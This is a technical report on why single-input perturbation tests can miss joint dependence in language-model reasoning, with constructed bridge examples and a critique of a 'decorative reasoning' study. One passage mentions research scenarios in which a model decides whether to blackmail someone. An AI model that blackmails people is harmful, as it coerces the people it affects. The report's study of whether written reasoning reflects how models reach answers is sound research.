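# Interaction effects missed by single-input perturbation tests of model reasoning

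## How a perturbation test of reasoning works

A perturbation test shows which parts of an input a system's output depends on. The experimenter runs the system on the original input, changes part of it, runs the system again and compares the two outputs. Researchers apply these tests to large language models because the models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading that reasoning isn't enough to tell whether the answer depends on it. A model may list six considerations and give an answer it would have given without them.

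Most of these tests change one part of the input at a time, which works well when each part contributes separately but can fail when parts matter jointly. For example, if either of two facts is enough to support the answer, deleting either one alone changes nothing, and a tester who stops there will conclude that the model used neither. An interaction is the difference between the joint effect of several changes and the sum of their separate effects.

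### A constructed example

Suppose someone asks a model whether a bridge is closed to lorries today and gives it three facts. The problem and its numbers are made up.

- Rule: the bridge closes to lorries whenever the wind exceeds 60 km/h.
- Wind: the wind at the bridge is 75 km/h this morning.
- Queue: lorries are queuing on the approach road.

The tester first chooses the units, which are the pieces of input that the test can switch on or off. Here the units are the three premises, which are facts or statements given to the model in its input. Other tests use smaller or larger units. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, remove single words, while Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, divide a text into sentences, paragraphs or whole documents. In a test of the model's own written reasoning, the usual unit is a reasoning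 step, either one sentence or one numbered item.

The tester then chooses which output to measure. The simplest measure is whether the final answer stays the same. A more sensitive one is the probability of an answer, or its log-odds. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the model gives the answer to the probability that it does not. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, 3 to about 95%, and −3 to about 5%.

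The choice of measure affects which changes a test detects. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a model's most likely next word was "complete", at 14.4%. When they deleted the word "and" from the preceding text, "complete" fell to 8.5% and "significant" became the most likely word, at 12.1%. A yes-or-no measure counts this as a change, but it would miss a far larger shift that left the most likely word the same. For whole responses, they therefore use a graded measure, the change in the average log-probability of the words the model originally wrote.

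In the bridge example, the output is the log-odds of the answer "closed", which is 3 with all three premises intact. The tester deletes the rule, reruns the model and gets −1, a drop of 4. Next, the tester restores the rule, deletes the wind reading and gets −2. Restoring the wind reading and deleting the queue report gives 2. A tester who can see only sampled answers, not probabilities, needs to repeat each run because a model may answer the same input differently each time.

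Three premises allow eight combinations, and the table lists a constructed output for each.

| Premises intact | Log-odds of "closed" | Probability of "closed" |
|---|---|---|
| rule, wind, queue | 3 | 95% |
| wind, queue | −1 | 27% |
| rule, queue | −2 | 12% |
| rule, wind | 2 | 88% |
| rule | −3 | 5% |
| wind | −2 | 12% |
| queue | −2 | 12% |
| none | −3 | 5% |

### Leave-one-out and add-one tests

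The table is a value function. For any set of units S, v(S) is the measured output when only the units in S are intact. Write N for the full set of n units and ∅ for the empty set. A leave-one-out test removes or alters one unit while all the others stay intact, and the score of unit i is

leave-one-out score of i = v(N) − v(N∖{i})

where N∖{i} means every unit except i. An add-one test presents one unit alone, with all the others removed or altered:

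add-one score of i = v({i}) − v(∅)

In the bridge problem, the leave-one-out scores are 4 for the rule, 5 for the wind reading and 1 for the queue report. The add-one scores are 0, 1 and 1. The rule looks important in the first test and worthless in the second, and both results are correct, because a rule about wind doesn't help a model that does not know the wind speed. All three premises together raise the log-odds by 6, from −3 to 3, but the leave-one-out scores add up to 10 and the add-one scores to 2. If every premise contributed separately, all three totals would be equal.

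Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, ran two tests on the written reasoning of 16 models, including o4-mini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus. In their necessity test, they removed one sentence at a time and checked whether the answer changed. In their sufficiency test, they presented each sentence alone and checked whether the model still reached its original answer.

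Computer scientists use the same design to study which component of a system produces its gains. The tutorial *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) describes leave-one-out under that name, but its "add-one-in" design is cumulative. The researcher starts from a baseline and keeps each component in place while adding the next, so every component after the first is measured with the earlier ones present. In this report, however, an add-one test starts from nothing each time.

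### Kinds of perturbation

Testers can switch a unit off in several ways. They can delete it, or corrupt a number in it while keeping the rest of the sentence, so that the wind reading becomes 45 km/h. They can replace it with a paraphrase, a neutral filler or a false statement. They can also cut off the model's reasoning just before a step and have the model regenerate the rest.

Deleting a premise and corrupting it measure different things. Deleting the wind reading leaves the model to guess, while changing it to 45 km/h gives the model evidence that the bridge is open. The corrupted version could therefore push the log-odds well below the −2 that deletion produced, giving the wind premise a higher score even though the model's use of it had not changed. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) uses deletion partly because writing consistent replacements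 requires a capable model, and because deletion is easy to apply to many steps at once. It also reports that intervening on a single step often has no measurable effect, so it intervenes on groups of steps.

Regeneration differs most from the rest. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied it to DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B on ten hard mathematics problems. For each sentence in a solution, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it. From the second batch they counted only those whose new sentence differed in meaning from the original, then measured how far apart the two distributions of final answers were. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt scored higher than sentences that carried out calculations. Because the model rewrites everything after the cut, the score covers all that the sentence led to, whereas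 a strict leave-one-out score would keep the remaining steps fixed.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models often write a deleted thought again later, so the researchers regenerated the text until the thought no longer reappeared and counted the attempts. In scenarios where a model decides whether to blackmail someone, they also found that inserting handwritten sentences changed the decision less than inserting sentences the model had produced itself. This raises the question of whether a perturbed input is still a fair version of the task.

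### Why leave-one-out is popular

A leave-one-out test of n units needs n + 1 runs, one on the intact input and one with each unit removed. It gives each unit a score, which an auditor can use to rank the units or colour the text. Liu and colleagues call leave-one-out perhaps the simplest and most interpretable notion of importance. In their version, a unit's score is the log-probability of the model's original response given the full text, minus the log-probability of the same response with that unit removed.

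That version requires access to the model's probabilities. A tester who only checks whether the answer changes needs neither the probabilities nor the model's weights, the internal numbers that companies usually keep secret. Basu and Chakraborty used the ordinary paid interfaces and put the cost of their tests at one to two dollars per model per task.

Single changes are also easy to interpret. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) points out that if only one input differs between two runs and the outputs differ, that input is responsible, "at least at that location in input space". The qualification matters for the bridge because the rule's score of 4 is correct when the wind reading is present, but the rule is worth nothing when the reading is removed.

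Leave-one-out testing requires many runs when the units are small and the text is long. Jiang and colleagues note that the number of runs needed to test every word of a written chain of reasoning against every earlier word grows with the square of the chain's length. So they instead remove each word of the prompt once and measure the effect on the whole response.

### Measuring a pairwise interaction

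To find out whether two units A and B interact, a tester needs four outputs, with all other units in the same state throughout:

interaction of A and B = v(both) − v(A only) − v(B only) + v(neither)

The same quantity can be written as [v(both) − v(B only)] − [v(A only) − v(neither)]. This is the effect of A when B is present minus the effect of A when B is absent. If the two effects are equal, the interaction is zero and the units are additive.

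The rule and the queue report have additive effects. With the wind reading intact in all four runs, the table gives an interaction of 3 − 2 − (−1) + (−2) = 0. The queue report adds 1 to the log-odds whether or not the rule is present. Deleting both premises lowers the log-odds by 5, the sum of their leave-one-out scores.

The rule and the wind reading do interact. With the queue report intact, the sum is 3 − (−2) − (−1) + (−2) = 4. The rule adds 4 when the wind reading is present and 0 when it is missing. Deleting both causes a drop of 5, although the drops from deleting each one alone add up to 9. A positive interaction means that two units contribute more together than they do separately. A negative interaction means that they overlap, so deleting both causes a larger drop than the separate deletions would suggest.

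Leave-one-out gives three of the four numbers in the formula but not v(neither), and repeating the runs or measuring them more precisely does not provide it. Suppose deleting both the rule and the wind reading had left the log-odds at −6 instead of −2. The interaction would then be 3 + 2 + 1 − 6 = 0, but every leave-one-out score would be unchanged. Only a joint test, which removes or alters two or more units at once, can distinguish these two models.

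Whether two premises interact also depends on the scale used to measure the output, so a claim that they interact is incomplete without that scale. The effects of the rule and the queue report are additive in log-odds, but in probabilities the same four runs give an interaction of 95.3 − 88.1 − 26.9 + 11.9, or about −8 percentage points. On a yes-or-no scale, the queue report has no leave-one-out effect because the model still answers "closed" without it.

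Liu and colleagues tested additivity in open models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families by comparing the effect of deleting a whole paragraph with the sum of the effects of deleting its sentences one by one. On questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, the two correlated at 0.97. This is good evidence that the sum is often a fair approximation when a model looks up facts in supplied documents. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because only a few passages tend to matter in lookup tasks. If a paragraph has only one important sentence, the two measures will agree, but this doesn't test how sentences combine.

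### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis, an older field, studies these questions for models of every kind, from climate simulations to cost forecasts. In *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis*, Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues define it most generally as the study of how a system's outputs relate to its inputs and are influenced by them. This includes how inputs influence outputs in combination. Razavi and colleagues trace the field's roots to the design of experiments, a branch of statistics that began with field trials in the early twentieth century.

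The dispute over one-at-a-time testing dates from those trials. In 1926 Sir John Russell, director of the Rothamsted agricultural station in England, advised experimenters to ask only one question at a time. Ronald Fisher, a statistician who worked for Russell, replied that year that it was better to vary several factors in one experiment. Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments" by R.A. Fisher*, judges that Fisher's view has clearly won in most areas of applied science and technology.

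*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010) names one-factor-at-a-time testing as the most popular practice in the computer-modelling literature and proves geometrically that it is inefficient. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) restate the argument in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*. The possible input values form a cube with the usual settings at its centre. Moving one input at a time never reaches a corner, and every point it reaches lies within the largest ball that fits inside the cube. With ten inputs, that ball fills only a quarter of one percent of the cube's volume. Premises that are either present or absent have no values in between, so only the corners exist. Leave-one-out testing covers the corner where every premise is present and the corners nearest to it, which with ten premises is 11 of the 1,024 combinations.

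Saltelli and colleagues also explain why modellers keep changing one input at a time. They trust their usual settings and do not want to stray far from them, a model is more likely to crash when many inputs move, and a single change is easy to interpret. In *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, Kozlova and Yeomans (2026) reviewed 131 papers that value investments under uncertainty and found that 66% still used one-at-a-time analysis. Four used a global method, which varies all the inputs together and works out how much each contributes. Many such valuation models multiply a quantity by a price, which is enough to produce an interaction. Doubling either one adds 100% to revenue, while doubling both adds 300%.

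## Forms of joint dependence that one-at-a-time tests miss

How units combine determines whether changing one alone has any effect. In a conjunction, the answer requires several units together. In a redundancy, any one of several units, or groups of units, is enough. An exclusive-or requires exactly one of two units, and a two-out-of-three majority requires at least two of three.

In each constructed example of these patterns, an imaginary model must say whether a bridge is closed to lorries. The model reasons perfectly and assumes the bridge is open unless the input shows otherwise. The output v(S) is 1 if the model answers "closed" and 0 if it answers "open".

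### Conjunction, redundancy and exclusive-or

Two premises, A and B, are enough to build each of these patterns.

- Conjunction: A is the rule that the bridge closes whenever the wind exceeds 60 km/h, and B is a wind reading of 75 km/h.
- Redundancy: A is a police notice that the bridge is closed, and B is a radio bulletin with the same news.
- Exclusive-or: A is a report that an operator pressed the barrier button at 7:00, and B is a report that an operator pressed it at 8:00. The rest of the input, which the tester leaves alone, explains that the barrier was open at dawn and that each press switches it between open and closed.

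| | Conjunction | Redundancy | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Output with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Output with B only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Output with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out score of each premise | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Add-one score of each premise | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Drop when both are removed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction | 1 | −1 | −2 |

Leave-one-out testing misses the redundancy. If the tester deletes the police notice, the model relies on the radio bulletin, and vice versa, so both premises score 0. A model that used neither premise and answered "closed" for some other reason would give the same three outputs, so only the run with both premises removed can distinguish the two models.

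A single deletion can still expose a redundancy if it starts from an input that already lacks one of the redundant premises. Once the radio bulletin has been removed, deleting the police notice changes the answer. The leave-one-out test misses the redundancy because it always starts from the full input, where the other premise is still available.

A graded output can reveal that each premise has an effect but still understate their joint effect. Suppose the log-odds of "closed" are 5 with both the notice and the bulletin, 4 with either one alone and −3 with neither. Each leave-one-out score is 1, so the two scores add up to 2, but removing both premises lowers the log-odds by 8. A tester who treats drops of 1 as noise will still conclude that neither premise matters.

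Add-one testing has the opposite weakness. It finds both premises in the redundancy but misses the conjunction, because adding a rule or a reading alone leaves the answer at "open".

Leave-one-out testing detects that both premises in the conjunction matter, but not that they work together. Each premise gets a score of 1, which is full credit for the answer, so the scores add up to 2 even though the premises together changed the output by only 1.

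This matters more when there are several conjunctions. Suppose the input contains a wind rule, a wind reading, an ice rule and a temperature reading. A sound model matches the wind rule to the wind reading and the ice rule to the temperature reading. Its log-odds of "closed" start at 0 and rise by 1 for each matched pair, so they are 2 with all four premises. Deleting any one premise breaks one pair, so all four leave-one-out scores are 1, and all four add-one scores are 0. A faulty model that matches the wind rule to the temperature reading and the ice rule to the wind reading gets the same scores. The tester can expose the error by deleting the wind rule and the wind reading together, which lowers the sound model's log-odds by 1 but the faulty model's by 2, because it breaks both of the faulty model's pairs.

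In the exclusive-or example, two presses leave the barrier open, so the model answers "open". Deleting either report leaves one press and changes the answer to "closed". Both single-unit tests detect the effect of each report, but with opposite signs. Each report lowers the output by 1 in the leave-one-out test and raises it by 1 in the add-one test. Both results are correct, since a press closes an open barrier and opens a closed one.

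Here, removing both reports together gives a misleading result. With both gone, the barrier is still open and the answer stays the same, so a tester who ran only this test would conclude that neither report mattered. A joint test has to be interpreted alongside the single removals.

If the barrier had been closed at dawn, leave-one-out scores would not distinguish this exclusive-or from a conjunction. The model would answer "closed" with both reports and "open" with either one alone, so each report would score 1, just as the rule and the wind reading do in the bridge example. The two cases differ only when both premises are removed, because the barrier is then closed again while the bridge counts as open.

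### Two-out-of-three majority

Suppose the bridge has three wind gauges, and the operator closes it when at least two of them show wind above the limit. The three premises are the readings of gauges A, B and C, all above the limit. The operator's rule stays in the input throughout.

| Readings intact | Output |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1 |
| Any two | 1 |
| Any one | 0 |
| None | 0 |

Every leave-one-out score is 0 because the two remaining readings are enough to produce the answer. Every add-one score is also 0 because one reading is never enough. But deleting any two readings together changes the answer. Basu and Chakraborty's necessity and sufficiency tests of written reasoning are a leave-one-out test and an add-one test, so both would miss a pattern like this.

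A careful tester could still recover the pattern from the raw outputs. A mask specifies which units are kept and which are removed in one run, so three units have eight masks. The leave-one-out test uses four of them and the add-one test uses the other four. Together, their outputs show that the answer holds with any two readings and fails with only one. The scores don't show this because each test compares its outputs only with its own starting point.

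With more units, the raw outputs are no longer enough to identify the form of joint dependence. Five premises have 32 masks, and the two tests together use 12 of them. Those 12 outputs would be the same whether the model needed any two, any three or any four of the premises. They would also be the same if the model needed either the pair A and B or the pair C and D, and never used E.

One extra run, with every unit removed, can detect a joint dependence that leave-one-out tests miss. If every leave-one-out score is 0 but removing all the units changes the output, their effects can't be additive, because additive effects would sum to the whole change. This test doesn't identify which units are involved.

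The majority also contains an interaction that no pair of units can account for. When reading C is missing, the model needs both A and B, so they form a conjunction with an interaction of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. When C is present, either A or B is enough, so they are redundant and their interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The presence of C therefore changes the interaction between A and B by −2. This change is a third-order interaction, where the order is the number of units involved.

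### Overdetermination in the theory of causation

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when two or more causes were each enough to produce it. Under a definition of causation that goes back to David Hume in 1748, a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. This definition has trouble with overdetermined effects, because the effect would still have happened if any one of the causes had been absent. A leave-one-out test applies the same definition to premises, so it can miss premises that are redundant with each other.

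Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, illustrate this with two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a dry forest. In one version, either match alone would burn down the forest, while in the other, both are needed. Under Hume's test, each match is a cause when both are needed, but neither is a cause when either would do. Halpern and Pearl note that under a purely counterfactual definition, the cause would instead be the fact that at least one match was lit. Removing both matches at once leads to much the same conclusion, since it shows that the pair matters without assigning a causal role to either one.

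Their own definition allows the test to take place under a contingency, which is an imagined change to other parts of the situation. It has three conditions:

- The cause and the effect both occurred.
- Under some contingency, the effect depends on the cause. With the cause in place, the contingency must not disturb the effect.
- The cause contains nothing superfluous. Lighting a match and sneezing doesn't count as a cause of the fire, because lighting the match is enough.

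To check whether the first match is a cause in the redundant version, suppose the second arsonist never dropped his. The forest now burns if the first match is lit and survives if it is not. This contingency is allowed because removing the second match while the first is still lit does not change the outcome. The first match is therefore a cause, and by the same argument so is the second. We can test premises the same way, by deleting the radio bulletin first and then testing the police notice.

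Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the number of changes into a score. If k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on a given cause, then

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Something that is not a cause under any allowed contingency has a degree of 0. When a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter's vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. When the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If n separate causes are each sufficient on their own, the other n − 1 must be removed before the remaining one becomes decisive, so each has a degree of 1/n.

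In the bridge example, the formula gives the police notice and the radio bulletin 1/2 each, whereas leave-one-out gave them 0. It also gives each of the three wind readings 1/2, because deleting one makes the other two decisive. The wind readings' degrees add up to 1.5, so they are not shares of a fixed total.

The score also indicates how much loss an outcome can withstand. Chockler and Halpern discuss a computer system that must reach a certain condition at least once and does so in three states. Each state has a score of 1/3, and the system still meets the requirement if any two fail. They add that many low scores can indicate needless duplication or an incomplete specification.

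Degree of responsibility handles redundancy correctly but does little to reveal conjunction. The wind rule and the wind reading each get a degree of 1, as would a premise that settled the answer by itself. The degrees would also be the same for the sound model and the confused model that paired its rules with the wrong readings.

The score can also be hard to compute. Chockler and Halpern cite a proof that even deciding whether one event caused another is NP-complete when every variable has two possible values, so no known algorithm can do it in polynomial time. The proof assumes the causal model is written out in full, but a tester who can only run a language model and observe its answers has to search for the right contingency by experiment.

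*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares the structural definition with the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, under which something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set. The police notice passes the test because it is sufficient alone. Each wind reading also passes because it is a necessary part of a sufficient pair.

A test that only deletes premises cannot distinguish one kind of case from redundancy. Chockler and Halpern describe Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, but Billy's would have shattered it if she had not thrown. A table of who threw and whether the bottle broke would be identical to the redundancy table, yet most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not. The structural definition gives the same answer if the causal model records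 which rock hit. Without that detail, both throws count as causes.

Language models could present the same problem. One model might use the police notice and the radio bulletin together, while another might use the notice when it was present and the bulletin only when the notice was missing. Both would give the same output under every mask, so neither single nor joint removals could distinguish them. A joint test can show that the bulletin could support the answer, but proving that the model used it requires evidence about what happened between input and output.

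### How much of the input space single changes reach

The geometric proof by Saltelli and Annoni in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* concerns inputs that can take any value within a range. If each of k inputs runs from 0 to 1, the cube of possible combinations has a volume of 1, and the ball that contains every single change from the centre has a radius of 1/2. The ball's share of the cube is therefore just its own volume:

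r(k) = π^(k/2) / (2^k · Γ(k/2 + 1))

The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to fractions, and for even k, Γ(k/2 + 1) is the factorial of k/2. The ball fills 79% of the square with two inputs and 52% of the cube with three. For ten inputs, the formula gives π⁵ / (1,024 × 120), or about 0.0025. One-at-a-time tests therefore miss at least 99.75% of the space.

The true coverage is even lower, because moving one input at a time also misses most of the ball. With k inputs, the tested points lie on a cross formed by k lines through the centre. *The Beginning and the End* explains that with two inputs, reaching a point inside the circle but off the cross would require changing both at once. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), a study of a battery model, calls the ten-input ratio "a very generous upper bound". The smallest convex shape that contains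 the cross gives a tighter bound. It fills 1/k! of the cube, or about one part in 3.6 million with ten inputs.

*The Beginning and the End* (2013) applies the argument to cosmology. Physicists who claim that the universe is finely tuned for life typically vary one physical constant at a time and ask whether life would still be possible. For the work's 31 parameters, the formula gives a ratio of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

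These percentages describe the region a design's points can reach, and a large unexplored region does not by itself prove a result wrong. Any finite number of runs covers zero volume, even at random points, but random points can fall anywhere in the cube, while one-at-a-time points always lie on the cross. This matters if the model behaves differently away from the cross. In a linear model, each input has the same effect everywhere, and Saltelli and colleagues accept one-at-a-time analysis in that case. In *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), an article in the university research magazine UABDivulga, Saltelli gives the example of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only for a particular combination of inputs. Changing each input separately would never reveal the danger.

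The volume calculation does not carry over to premises that are either present or absent, since these occupy only the corners of the cube. The corresponding measure is the share of masks that the test visits:

share of masks visited = (n + 1) / 2^n

With ten premises, the test visits 11 of 1,024 masks, or about 1.1%. With 20 premises, it visits 21 of 1,048,576, or 0.002%. Running an add-one test as well roughly doubles these shares, but they remain small.

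As with the volumes, a tiny share of the outputs can still be enough if the units are additive, because the n + 1 outputs then determine all the others. The output for any mask equals v(N) minus the sum of the leave-one-out scores of the removed units. The tester can check whether the units are additive by using this formula to predict the output when, for example, four of ten premises are missing, and then running that mask. A mismatch larger than the noise proves that some of the units interact, although a match on one mask doesn't rule out interactions elsewhere. The redundant notices fail this check because their scores predict no change when both are deleted, but the output does change.

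### How often published analyses use single changes

Saltelli and colleagues examined how researchers in other fields carry out sensitivity analysis. They searched for journal articles from 2012 to 2017 on sensitivity analysis, uncertainty and modelling, took the 20 most-cited papers in each of 19 subject areas, and kept the 280 that were suitable. They reported that 42% of these did not properly explore the space of inputs, an elementary requirement that involves varying inputs together instead of one at a time.

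The 42% needs some care because the paper's main results table classes 34% of the papers as one-at-a-time, 41% as global and 25% as unclear or containing no sensitivity analysis. The 42% appears to leave out that last group. In the breakdown by subject, 215 of the 512 entries with an identifiable method are one-at-a-time, which is 42%. But that breakdown counts a paper once for each subject it is filed under, so 280 papers produce 635 entries. The 2017 preprint by Saltelli and colleagues gives the split as 42% one-at-a-time and 58% global. The published conclusion also gives a range, from just over 20% if every model of unclear form was linear to as much as 65%.

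Each figure counts unsuitable designs, not wrong answers. Saltelli and colleagues classified the papers' methods and did not rerun the models, so some of the one-at-a-time papers may have ranked their inputs correctly. But they have good reason to doubt that this happened often, because they could identify only 7% of the models as linear, while 61% were clearly nonlinear.

The UABDivulga article reported a far higher earlier estimate of 96% deficient analyses for 2014. It was based on a study that searched papers for the names of known global methods. Saltelli and colleagues explain that such a search exaggerates the problem because some authors use a simple global method, such as a scatterplot of randomly sampled inputs, without naming a recognised technique. Others write "sensitivity analysis" when they only mean a calculation of how uncertain the result is. The later review also looked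 only at highly cited papers, which should be better than average.

More than 70% of the sampled papers in immunology and microbiology used global methods, compared with about 20% in business and management and about 10% in pharmacology and toxicology. Medical researchers commonly varied all the inputs together to find the overall uncertainty, then varied them one at a time to decide which were responsible. Of the 35 methodology papers in the sample, 24 recommended global methods. Saltelli and colleagues suspect that one-at-a-time testing persists partly because researchers copy highly cited papers, assuming their methods are sound. They also pass on the economist Edward Leamer's suggestion that a proper analysis can be unwelcome because it may reveal a wide range of possible results.

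The review's definition of a global method also includes designs that change one input at a time but repeat this from many starting points. Such a design could detect the redundancy between the police notice and the radio bulletin, because some of its runs would delete the notice when the bulletin was already missing.

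## Redundant reasoning steps mistaken for unused ones

When language models reason, they often restate the question, work out a result, check it and then state it again. If a tester deletes one sentence at a time, the answer will usually stay the same because the remaining sentences still contain the information needed. In March 2026 Basu and Chakraborty published deletion scores for 16 models and concluded that most of them write decorative reasoning, which has no influence on the answer. But many of their scores would look the same if the reasoning contained several steps that were each enough to support the answer.

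### The step-removal study

Basu and Chakraborty asked the models to think step by step on up to six tasks, including film-review sentiment, school arithmetic, news topics and medical exam questions. They split each response into sentences and dropped any shorter than 15 characters. A response with n sentences then needed 2n + 3 more runs: n with one sentence missing, n with one sentence alone and three with the sentences in random order.

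The necessity score is the share of sentences whose removal changed the answer. The sufficiency score is the share of sentences that led the model to its original answer when it saw no other reasoning. The researchers also told models to answer 100 examples of each task without reasoning, and compared their accuracy with and without it. They then used two thresholds to sort 22 model-task pairs.

| | Reasoning adds more than 20 points of accuracy | Reasoning adds 20 points or less |
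|---|---|---|
| Necessity above 20% | genuine reasoning (7 pairs) | no pairs |
| Necessity of 20% or less | scaffolding (6 pairs) | decorative reasoning (9 pairs) |

On sentiment, GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 0.1% and a sufficiency of 98.2%, and Basu and Chakraborty call its reasoning decorative. Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model, had a necessity of 1.4% and a sufficiency of 90.9% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Its accuracy was 96% with reasoning and 2% without, which makes it a case of scaffolding. In their view, writing out steps helps the model, but the content of any particular step does not matter.

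One of their examples of decorative reasoning shows why the scores are ambiguous. The review reads "very, very slow", and GPT-5.4 wrote four sentences about it, saying that "slow" names a flaw, that the tone is critical, that extreme slowness is bad and that the reviewer is dissatisfied. Deleting any one sentence left the answer unchanged, and each sentence alone was enough to produce it. Since every sentence supports the same answer, a model that relied on all of them would also give these results.

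### The redundancy bound

Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that a model with several routes to its answer would look decorative in their test. To rule this out, they suppose that the reasoning contains k independent routes, each sufficient to reach the answer. Deleting one step can break at most one of the k routes, so they argue that necessity cannot exceed 1/k:

necessity ≤ 1/k, and therefore k ≤ 1/necessity

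For GPT-5.4 on sentiment, necessity is 0.001, so k is at most 1,000, which is compatible with two routes. The paper instead reads this as at least 1,000 routes and rejects redundancy because that number is implausible. One thousand routes would indeed be absurd, since GPT-5.4 wrote about seven sentences per review and each independent route needs at least one sentence of its own.

When two or more routes lead to the same answer and share no steps, deleting any one step leaves at least one complete route, so the answer does not change. Each step's necessity is therefore exactly 0. By contrast, the degree of responsibility would be 1/2 for each of two interchangeable steps.

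Necessity measures how much the routes overlap. If adding steps never spoils an answer, then

necessity = (number of steps that belong to every sufficient set) / n

Suppose a five-step text has one route through steps 1, 2 and 3 and another through steps 1, 4 and 5. Only step 1 belongs to both, so necessity is 1/5. If the second route did not need step 1, necessity would be 0.

Redundancy can just as easily produce an average of 0.1%. If 99 out of 100 ten-step responses each contain two independent routes to the answer, none of their 990 single-step deletions changes it. If the remaining response has one indispensable step, one deletion in 1,000 changes the answer, so necessity is 0.1% even though almost every response has only two routes. The true rate for GPT-5.4 could even be zero, because Basu and Chakraborty give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 0.7% for rates this low.

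The paper also defines a step as informationally necessary if it carries information about the answer beyond what the question and all the other steps provide. This definition has the same weakness. If two steps contain the same information, neither adds anything to the other, so neither counts as necessary.

A high necessity score is more informative than a low one. If deleting a step changes the answer, the remaining steps do not contain a complete route to the answer, so the response cannot have two independent routes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, had a necessity score of 91% on GSM8K, which would imply little redundancy.

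This holds only if the model gave a readable answer after each deletion. On sentiment, OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 88% and a sufficiency of 1.6%. Every review is either positive or negative, so random guesses would have matched the original answer about half the time, and the prompt for the single-sentence test also repeated the whole review. A match rate of 1.6% suggests that most replies contained no label the scoring program could find. If the program counted such replies as changed answers, it would have inflated the necessity score.

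A similar fault did occur on the news-topic task, where the program that extracted answers at first picked up topic words from the middle of the reasoning. After Basu and Chakraborty corrected the program, Claude Opus's measured necessity on that task fell from 73% to 3.5%.

### What the no-reasoning and single-step runs can establish

The no-reasoning condition shows the model's output with all the steps missing, which single deletions do not. The four conditions for Kimi-K2.5 on GSM8K are shown together below.

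| Reasoning available | Result |
|---|---|
| All steps | 96% of answers correct |
| All but one step | original answer in 98.6% of runs |
| One step alone | original answer in 90.9% of runs |
| None | 2% of answers correct |

At face value, this matches the example of the police notice and the radio bulletin. Any one step is almost enough, no particular step is needed, and the answer fails when all of them are missing. Additive effects could not produce this pattern. Kimi wrote an average of 5.5 steps per problem, so if deleting each step caused a 1.4-point drop, the drops would add up to about 8 points, whereas removing all the reasoning caused a 94-point drop.

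Basu and Chakraborty describe scaffolding steps as interchangeable, which is close to calling them redundant. But the content of interchangeable steps may still matter, just as the shape of a key matters even when there are two copies. To show that the content is irrelevant, a tester would have to replace all the steps with unrelated text of the same length and find that the answer did not change.

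The pattern also has other explanations. A step may state the answer, so the model only has to copy the number. The model may also ignore the step and solve the problem again, which it can do because the test prompts for the other tasks follow the sentiment version and repeat the original input.

The 2% accuracy without reasoning, which seems to rule out a fresh solution, is itself doubtful. Without reasoning, Kimi scored 3% on sentiment, where guessing would give about 50%. It scored 0% on both tasks when the researchers tried three versions of the prompt. They take this as proof that the output format was not to blame and that the model cannot answer without reasoning. But a model can be wrong every time on a two-way question only if it can identify the right answer. More likely, most of its replies contained no readable answer, in which case the scores are weak evidence of what Kimi can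 do without reasoning.

The sufficiency score is the raw output with only step i intact, v({i}), whereas the add-one score subtracts the output with no steps intact, v(∅). Without that baseline, a high sufficiency score could mean either that each step is enough on its own or that the model needs no steps. A better control would use the same prompt as the single-step test, with the problem included but no steps.

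GPT-5.4's 98.2% on sentiment has this problem too. The model saw the whole review along with the single sentence, and could probably have classified the sentiment from the review alone. The review also stayed in the prompt during the necessity test, so the model always had another way to reach the answer.

The strongest evidence for the decorative group is the accuracy comparison. DeepSeek-V3.2 was one point less accurate on sentiment with reasoning than without it, so it did not need the reasoning to classify the reviews. It may still have used the reasoning when it was there, because the review and the reasoning could be redundant with each other. Giving the model the reasoning without the review, or reasoning that argues for the opposite verdict, would help show whether it used the reasoning.

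An experiment by Basu and Chakraborty suggests that some of the steps do influence the answer. They wrote reviews with a single cue and reviews with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. Necessity was higher on the conflicting reviews than on the single-cue ones, rising from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 3% to 35% for Claude Opus. This is consistent with redundancy, since one sentence can change the answer when the evidence is nearly balanced but has no visible effect when all the evidence points the same way.

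### The True-Thinking Score

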